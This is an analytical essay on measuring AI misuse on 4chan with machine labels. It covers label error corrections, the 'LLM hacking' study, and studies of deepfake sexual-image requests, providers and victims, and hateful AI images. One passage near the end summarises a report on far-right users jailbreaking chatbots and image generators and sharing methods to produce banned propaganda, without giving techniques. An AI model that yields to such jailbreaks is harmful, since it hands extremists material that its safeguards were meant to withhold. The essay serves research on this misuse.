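If a model's error rates are constant, trends look smaller but aren't reversed. Subtracting one month's observed rate from another's cancels the 1 − Sp term and leaves the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives this equation for comparing any two groups. With the illustrative recall of 0.70 and specificity of 0.998, a label whose true share of posts doubled from 0.5% to 1.0% would appear to rise from 0.549% to 0.898%, an increase of 64%.

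Changing error rates are more dangerous. If the rare label's true rate stayed at 0.5% while specificity fell from 0.998 to 0.996, perhaps because the model mistook a newly popular phrase for a request, the observed rate would rise by 36%. Recall can also fall as users coin words that a keyword list lacks, which would make steady activity look like a decline.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) repeatedly estimates how common toxic comments were on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube using a fixed classifier, and treats changes in the data as a central problem. Researchers who check a model once and apply the result to later months have to assume that some measures of its accuracy stay the same, and their estimate depends on which ones they choose. Suppose they check the rare label in June, when the model flags 0.549% of posts, and it flags 0.898% in November. If recall and specificity have stayed the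 same, the true rate in November is 1.0%. If precision and the share of misses among unflagged posts have stayed the same instead, it is 0.72%.

The first assumption suits a board where requests became more common but still read the same way. The second suits one where an ambiguous phrase became more common but meant a request as often as before. Hand-coding a new random sample each month avoids choosing between these assumptions, but the sample needs to be large. In the example with 200 hand-coded posts, each estimate has a margin of 3.1 points, so the difference between two months has a margin of about 4.4 points. A rise from 24% to 27% could easily be noise.

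Medeiros and colleagues report mentions of resources by month, with a brief spike in July and August 2025. They suggest the spike may reflect activity that moved to 4chan after a large model-hosting site removed models of real people in May. Their collection starts on 9 June, so it has no baseline from before the removal. June also covers only 22 days, and if the monthly figures are raw totals, a constant daily rate would produce a 41% rise from June to July. The keyword rules may also cover the vocabulary of some months better than others, depending on when people wrote the 400 hand-coded posts. Daily rates and a small random sample from each month would have dealt with the last two problems, but not with the missing baseline.

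Counting all posts avoids labelling errors. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the number of posts on the Adult Requests board with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other data built to follow the board's earlier trend. After the US House of Representatives passed a bill against deepfake pornography and a major deepfake site closed, the board received on average 3,294.2 more posts than the control.

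They then conclude that the extra posts were mainly requests, because 86.1% of the opening posts they sampled were requests. But that figure leaves out replies and is an average over the whole study period, so it doesn't show what the extra posts were. Separate samples from before and after the two events, including replies, would have tested the claim.

Errors can also differ between groups at a single time. Cui and colleagues found that 25.21% of requests for images of celebrities got a response, compared with 21.72% for other people. They matched requests to responses by face when the request had a picture, and by name when it had only text. Text-only requests usually name somebody famous, so name matching was probably more common for celebrity requests. If one method finds more of the real matches than the other, that difference could explain some or all of the 3.5-point gap.

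The same problem is harder to see when researchers use labels in a regression, for example to test whether longer threads attract more requests. When Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and used them uncorrected as the outcome of a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Using the corrected labels instead fixes this, because the correction also removes errors that vary with thread length.

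### "LLM hacking"

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. The term "LLM hacking" is modelled on p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. LLM hacking happens earlier, when researchers choose the model, prompt and settings that produce the labels, and it can be accidental.

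Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and counted a machine-label result as wrong if it differed from the human-label result in significance or direction.

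| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 32.1% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column of errors covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where the labels did show one. The overall risk gives the two groups equal weight. GPT-4o-mini, the model that Cui and colleagues used, led to a wrong conclusion a third of the time. Even when a model correctly found a difference, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

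The reference for these figures is another significance test, and results close to the 5% threshold can flip for trivial reasons. Error rates approached 70% near that threshold, where two sets of human labels would presumably disagree fairly often too. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human coders disagreed about, which made the tasks easier than labelling 4chan posts. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, but high accuracy was not a reliable safeguard. On one task, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human coders didn't predict a lower risk either.

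Deliberately choosing a model and prompt to get a desired result was easy. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Some of this is the effect of many attempts, since 90 unrelated tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, the 94.4% figure fell to 69.7%. A reader who sees one model and one prompt in a paper can't tell how many others the researchers tried, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tested.

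Baumann and colleagues also found that the style of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that their statistical model could account for. They compared broad types of prompt, such as those with and without examples, while holding accuracy constant, so their analysis would not credit a prompt for improving accuracy. This may be why their result seems to conflict with that of Umansky and colleagues, who found that rewording a prompt moved the estimated prevalence by 18 points or more. Baumann and colleagues' model explained only about 15% of the total variation, so most of what makes a particular conclusion go wrong remains unknown.

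Hand-coded texts helped most. Using 100 of them and no machine labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought them down to the intended 5%. But the corrected methods missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 hand-coded texts, ignoring the machine labels gave the best overall results, with a risk of about 20%.

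This last result probably doesn't carry over to 4chan. The datasets contained at most about 10,000 texts and often fewer than 2,000, and human labels for the whole dataset served as the "true" answer. A hand-coded sample of 1,000 could therefore make up more than half of the reference it was tested against, which favours hand-coding. On a board with 80,366 posts, a sample of 1,000 covers just over 1%, so machine labels for the rest can add much more.

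## What labelled posts have shown about AI misuse on 4chan

The two main studies describe different kinds of activity. In the /b/ thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, most posts share or discuss images, and a small number teach other users how to make their own. On Adult Requests, Cui and colleagues found that about one post in five asked someone else to do the work. The table lists the main findings, the labels used for each, and the accuracy check that applies.

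| Finding | Labels behind it | Accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of /b/ posts mention a resource | Keyword rules | Macro F1 of 0.92 |
| Educators write 1.3% of /b/ posts | SetFit's actor labels | Macro F1 of 0.85 |
| 40 of 71 new image-makers on /b/ had earlier contact with educators | SetFit's actor labels, for named users only | None for this group |
| 21.00% of posts on Adult Requests are requests | GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% accuracy on 200 posts |
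| 74.75% of those requests target non-celebrities | Names in the text, otherwise Gemini | 88% accuracy on 100 images |
| 55.78% of abusive images and videos show non-celebrities | Image detectors, then Gemini | 88% accuracy on 100 images |
| 3.7% of requests on /b/ are fulfilled | Request labels and replies | None reported |
| 22.60% of requests on Adult Requests get a response | Request labels and face or name matching | None reported |

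### Resources and teaching on /b/

The keyword rules found at least one resource in 34,276 posts, or 12%. LoRAs were mentioned most often (13,834 times), followed by models (10,009) and prompts (6,209). These labels have the best score of the four groups, but the category is broad. Asking for a file or complaining about one counts as mentioning a resource, and so does naming a prolific image-maker, which is one of the 16 resource types.

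Medeiros and colleagues also report that 75% of resource requests were for tools that let people make images themselves. They counted all 8,125 requests that mentioned a resource, but at least 3,150 of these lack the action label for requesting a resource. Many of those users were presumably asking for an image and only mentioned a tool in passing, so the 75% is better evidence of which tools people talk about than of what they ask for.

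The figure for educators is probably too low. In the hand-coded sample, 11.75% of posts had the label. That sample seems to have over-represented posts mentioning LoRAs by a factor of 3.5, and if it did the same for educators, their true share would be about 3.4%. SetFit's count of 1,241 posts sharing a resource also looks too low, because the keyword rules found 4,014 posts that mentioned a file-sharing service, and only 1,702 of these were requests. Some of the other 2,312 may have delivered finished images, but it would be surprising if so few of them shared a tool.

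Of the 391 people who posted under a name, 172 posted images they had made. Seventy-one of these had first appeared in some other role, usually chatting, and 40 of the 71 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. Because this group is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 45% to 67%.

Medeiros and colleagues conclude that educators turn casual participants into image-makers. They give one example that fits this well, in which a user asked for a training guide, received it, and later posted a first image. But they don't report how many of the 219 named users who never posted images had also met an educator. If about half had, the 56.3% would be weak evidence for their conclusion. People who post often have more chances to both meet an educator and post an image, so a fair comparison would match each new image-maker with someone who had written about as many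 posts but never posted an image.

Labelling errors could also create false converts. If SetFit missed a user's first few images, that user would seem to have started out talking and only later made images. Coders could settle this by reading all the posts by the 71 named users.

The University of Florida's October 2026 press release, *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, misreports the study's finding that 56.3% of new image-makers had met an educator. It gives the figure as the share of educators who helped less experienced users advance, but the 40 image-makers who had met an educator could all have met the same three.

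Medeiros and colleagues suggest that mentions of resources rose briefly in July and August 2025 because a model-hosting site had removed models of real people in May. In support of this, one poster explained in July that people had to make new LoRAs privately after the ban. But that same May, a major deepfake site closed and the US passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Any of the three events could have sent people to 4chan.

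Removing a model from a hosting site may affect where people get it more than whether they can get it. Cui and colleagues found that about 63% of the sexual models that users linked to on Adult Requests had at some point disappeared from the site that first hosted them but were still available elsewhere.

### Requests and providers on Adult Requests

GPT-4o-mini labelled 16,876 posts on Adult Requests as requests. Allowing for its error rate, their share was between 16% and 26%, so requests were common on the board even at the low end. Other studies of 4chan have found very different shares because they started from different collections.

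| Study | Posts searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | All posts crawled on Adult Requests | 21.00% are requests |
| Medeiros and colleagues | One recurring /b/ thread | 6.27% request an image, and 9.4% request anything |
| Oehmig | 7,616 posts containing terms such as "deepfake" | 38.43% contain a solicitation keyword |

Oehmig's figure is the highest partly because the keyword search had already removed most unrelated posts. It also includes some posts that aren't requests, because people who make images use the same commanding phrases as people who want them, for example when they invite others to send in photographs.

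Cui and colleagues identified 61 "active providers", meaning named users who had each posted at least five abusive images or videos. Together they posted 4,981 items, or 20.66% of the total, and one of them posted 780. The researchers conclude that a small core of providers sustains the board. That may be true, but the other 79% of items came from people who posted anonymously or only occasionally under a name, and there could be a few dozen of them or several thousand.

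The evidence that providers increase demand is somewhat better. Named providers started the five threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads. Some users may have been waiting for that provider to return, in which case the new threads affected when they asked more than whether they asked. Seventeen of the 61 also gave practical advice on hardware, prompts or training, so there was some teaching on this board too.

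The study also estimates which models people used. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to one family of open-weight models and 66.5% of the videos to a single open-weight model. Cui and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these attributions, and customised models could confuse the detector. However, a model from the same image family was the most common base for the 4,216 customised models that users linked to, which makes the image result more believable.

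### Celebrities and other targets

The most striking claim in Cui and colleagues' paper is that most targets are now ordinary people. This claim is much better supported for requests than for finished images and videos.

Of the 16,876 requests, 12,615 (74.75%) were for people classified as non-celebrities. The classifier checks the text for a famous name and, if there isn't one, uses Gemini to check the photograph. Gemini was wrong on 12% of the 100 hand-labelled images. If it was wrong on the same share of all requests, and every mistake turned a celebrity into a non-celebrity, the true non-celebrity share would be about 63%. If the request detector's errors were also all false alarms, and all of those were classified as non-celebrities, the share would be about 55%, still a majority.

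For the finished images and videos, however, the same calculation leaves it unclear whether non-celebrities are the majority. Their measured share is 55.78%, and with an error rate of 12% the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%. The answer depends on the kind of mistakes Gemini made. If it correctly recognised 88% of celebrities and 88% of other people, the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the share of non-celebrities to 58%. If it recognised 80% of celebrities and 96% of other people, its accuracy on an evenly mixed sample would still be 88%, but the corrected share would be 47%.

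The second pattern is more likely, because the prompts tell Gemini to be cautious and anyone it fails to recognise counts as a non-celebrity. This could also partly explain why 60.26% of targets in videos were labelled non-celebrities, compared with 53.47% in images, since a face is probably harder to recognise in a moving, generated clip than in a still picture. Reporting how many of the 12 errors went each way would have allowed a correction, and hand-labelling a few hundred more images and video frames would have made it fairly precise.

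The accuracy check may miss errors over minor influencers, whom the study counts as celebrities. The people who labelled the 100 images are unlikely to have recognised most such influencers, and if they and Gemini both mistook one for a private person, the check would record a correct answer. About a third of the people labelled as non-celebrities in the requests would have to be influencers before non-celebrities were no longer the majority. That seems a lot, but one provider's rules excluded Instagram personalities along with celebrities, which suggests that people often asked for them.

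Cui and colleagues write that users predominantly target people in their own social circles, but the "non-celebrity" label doesn't show this, because it also covers strangers whose photographs a user found online. Some providers asked requesters to explain their relationship to the target, so the posts contain evidence about these relationships. Coders could label the relationship whenever a requester states it and report how often requesters don't.

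The paper presents 55.78% as a large shift from the 4.7% in earlier research. The comparison is misleading if it is meant to show a change over time. The earlier work includes a study of a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets and another of websites where people share models, and these models are easiest to train on someone with many public photographs. Adult Requests did not restrict targets to celebrities. Non-celebrities may well have become more common targets as the tools improved and came to need only one photograph, but showing this would take two samples from the same board, several years apart.

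On the other hand, the share of celebrities may have been higher than usual because the 41 days that Cui and colleagues studied included the 2026 Winter Olympics. *Abusing Athletes*, a report by López G. for the research company Graphika, describes 4chan users making sexual images of several female athletes during the Games.

The percentages are also shares of files rather than of people. The board's abusive images and videos showed 2,700 different celebrities, who appeared in about four files each on average, and the ten most frequent accounted for 15.71% of the celebrity files. Non-celebrities each appeared in only a few files, so they probably make up more than 55.78% of the victims, even if Gemini's errors mean their share of the files is lower than that.

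In both studies, almost all the shared models depicted women. On Adult Requests, 98.6% of the 864 sexual LoRAs of specific people depicted female celebrities. Guides linked from the /b/ thread led to 156 LoRAs of 141 celebrities, none of them men. These figures come from the models' titles and the guides' contents, so errors in labelling posts don't affect them. The figures leave out most private individuals, because people rarely publish models of them.

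### Two different fulfilment rates

Medeiros and colleagues found that 3.7% of requests were fulfilled, while Cui and colleagues found 22.60%. The two studies measured different things, but part of the difference is probably real. Adult Requests was a board for making requests, and some providers opened threads offering a menu of effects. The /b/ thread was used mainly by people who made their own images. The studies also collected their posts several months apart.

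| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 26,523, of which 17,702 were for images | 16,876, for images |
| What counts as an answer | A reply containing media or a resource | An abusive image or video showing the same face, or the person named |
| Where the answer must be | In a direct reply to the request | Anywhere in the thread |
| Requests answered | 983 (3.7%), of which 62 were for images (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.60%) |

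The 3.7% is an average of two very different rates. Of the 8,821 requests that were not for images, 921 (10.4%) were fulfilled. People who asked for tools or information were about 30 times as likely to get what they wanted as people who asked for an image. This fits the paper's view that the /b/ community would rather teach than take orders.

The figure of 62 fulfilled image requests looks too low. Other users replied to 7,365 of the 17,702 image requests, so fewer than 1% of the requests that got a reply got one containing media or a resource. About 42% of all posts in the thread had an image or video attached, and replies to image requests probably did more often than that 1% suggests. The most likely explanation is that the count depended on SetFit's labels for sharing or responding, which seem to miss many posts. The paper also describes most months as having three fulfilled requests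 out of 100 to 200, which is at least 1.5%, but 17,702 requests over five and a half months is more than 3,000 a month. The researchers had already recorded whether each post had an attachment, so counting the replies with one would show how much of the low 0.4% rate is due to the labels.

A provider can also answer a request without clicking on it, by posting the finished image further down the thread. Cui and colleagues would catch such a reply, which Medeiros and colleagues would miss.

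But searching the whole thread for a match creates false matches. Cui and colleagues treat two faces as the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.3, and they don't report how often this is wrong. Small error rates add up because the program compares each request with every abusive image in the thread. If 1% of comparisons between different people's faces passed the threshold, a request in a thread with 50 abusive images would have about a 39% chance of at least one false match. The average thread had only about seven such images, but the threads with the most requests probably had many more.

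The method can also overcount answered requests for popular targets. If five users ask for the same actress and a provider posts one image of her, all five requests count as answered. But the method misses images that providers delivered through a file-sharing link or a private chat, and Cui and colleagues saw many links of both kinds.

A common definition would have to settle several questions:

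- Only requests for images should count, with requests for tools reported separately.
- The answer should come after the request.
- Researchers should decide whether an answer must be a direct reply, and whether one in the next thread counts, since the /b/ community started a new thread about five times a day.
- Repeated requests for the same person should count once, or the paper should report both totals.
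- Coders should read a random sample of requests, with the rest of the thread, to find out how many answers the program missed or invented.

Both research teams could already calculate the share of image requests that later received a direct reply with an image or video attached, which would allow a comparison between the two boards. This figure would miss unlinked answers and include some irrelevant pictures, but it would have both problems on each board. Cui and colleagues could then report how many of their face matches were also direct replies, which would show how many answers the direct-reply measure misses.

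### Hateful images and jailbreaks

Research on other kinds of AI misuse on 4chan is older and relies on much smaller samples. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, hand-coded 66 AI-generated images from April to July 2024. Of these, 69.7% showed recognisable figures, 28.8% contained racist elements, 28.8% were antisemitic and 9.1% included Nazi imagery. An image could belong to several categories.

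The paper starts from 900 images that it describes as coming from the /pol/ board. More than 800 of them came from a Twitter account known for posting material from /pol/, and about 100 came directly from 4chan threads devoted to "memetic warfare". Whoever ran the account presumably chose images that would get attention, and the threads existed to produce propaganda, so neither source can show what AI-generated images on /pol/ are usually like.

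Gaba and De Cristofaro ran all 900 images through a detector and kept the 100 that scored above 0.85 for being artificial. They don't explain how these 100 became the 66 unique images that they coded. They give no accuracy for the detector, and the high threshold probably excluded some of the more realistic images. They also report no agreement between coders, although people often disagree about whether a meme is racist or is mocking racists. Even for a random sample of 66, the 95% confidence interval around 28.8% would run from 19% to 41%.

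The study shows that people were using AI to make racist and antisemitic images and share them on 4chan in 2024. To estimate how common this was, researchers could draw a random sample of images from the whole board and have two people label each one.

In *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Molas and Lopes (2024) studied how far-right users jailbreak AI models, or get around their safety rules. Molas and Lopes searched far-right groups on 4chan, Telegram, X and Reddit for posts about AI and kept 337 relevant messages, comments and images. Users exchanged advice on getting chatbots and image generators to produce banned material, and often improved each other's methods. They wanted to use AI for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising.

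The researchers chose all 337 items for their relevance, which is reasonable for learning which methods people discussed, but the sample can't show what share of far-right users do this or whether it is becoming more common. Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreaking or AI-assisted fraud on imageboards comparable to the two studies of sexual images. Keyword rules would probably find many of the jailbreaking posts, since people often name the model they are trying to fool. Fraud would be harder to find, because fraudsters have little reason to announce their plans on a public board.

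### What the boards leave out

Even for sexual images, 4chan accounts for only a small part of the activity. Cui and colleagues found 24,105 abusive images and videos in 41 days, or about 590 a day. They also cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that X's chatbot produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, which is more than 400 times as many. "Sexualised" is probably a broader category than the explicit material on Adult Requests, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

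Commercial apps are another large omission, because people who use them don't need to ask for help on a forum. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned at least one such app, and two thirds of them had also posted a referral link, often to earn free credits. Counting these posts measures advertising, and only the companies that run the apps can see how many images they produce. The paper also cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries where pupils, who may never have visited 4chan, had used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates.

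Dedicated websites host more of the material. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports on research into these sites, many of which rely on large, well-known technology companies for their infrastructure. A study of 4chan includes these sites only when somebody posts a link.

Private groups are harder still to measure. In the /b/ thread, veterans wrote 8% of the posts but 33.8% of those that mentioned one encrypted messaging app. One user justified sharing images in private groups by saying the law didn't technically cover it, and another reserved more extreme images for those groups. If habits like these are common, counts of public posts underestimate both how much material there is and how extreme it gets.

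The boards also change quickly. Adult Requests closed in May 2026, and Open Measures found that discussion of AI image-making on the Technology board increased in late June and spiked in early August. It links this partly to people who wanted to make sexual images of real people. However, the published data start on 20 May, so they include little or nothing from before the closure. A new model release could also have caused some of the increase. Posts combining AI and sexual terms often increased at the same times as general discussion of the tools, but this could also happen if a fixed share of all AI discussion was sexual.
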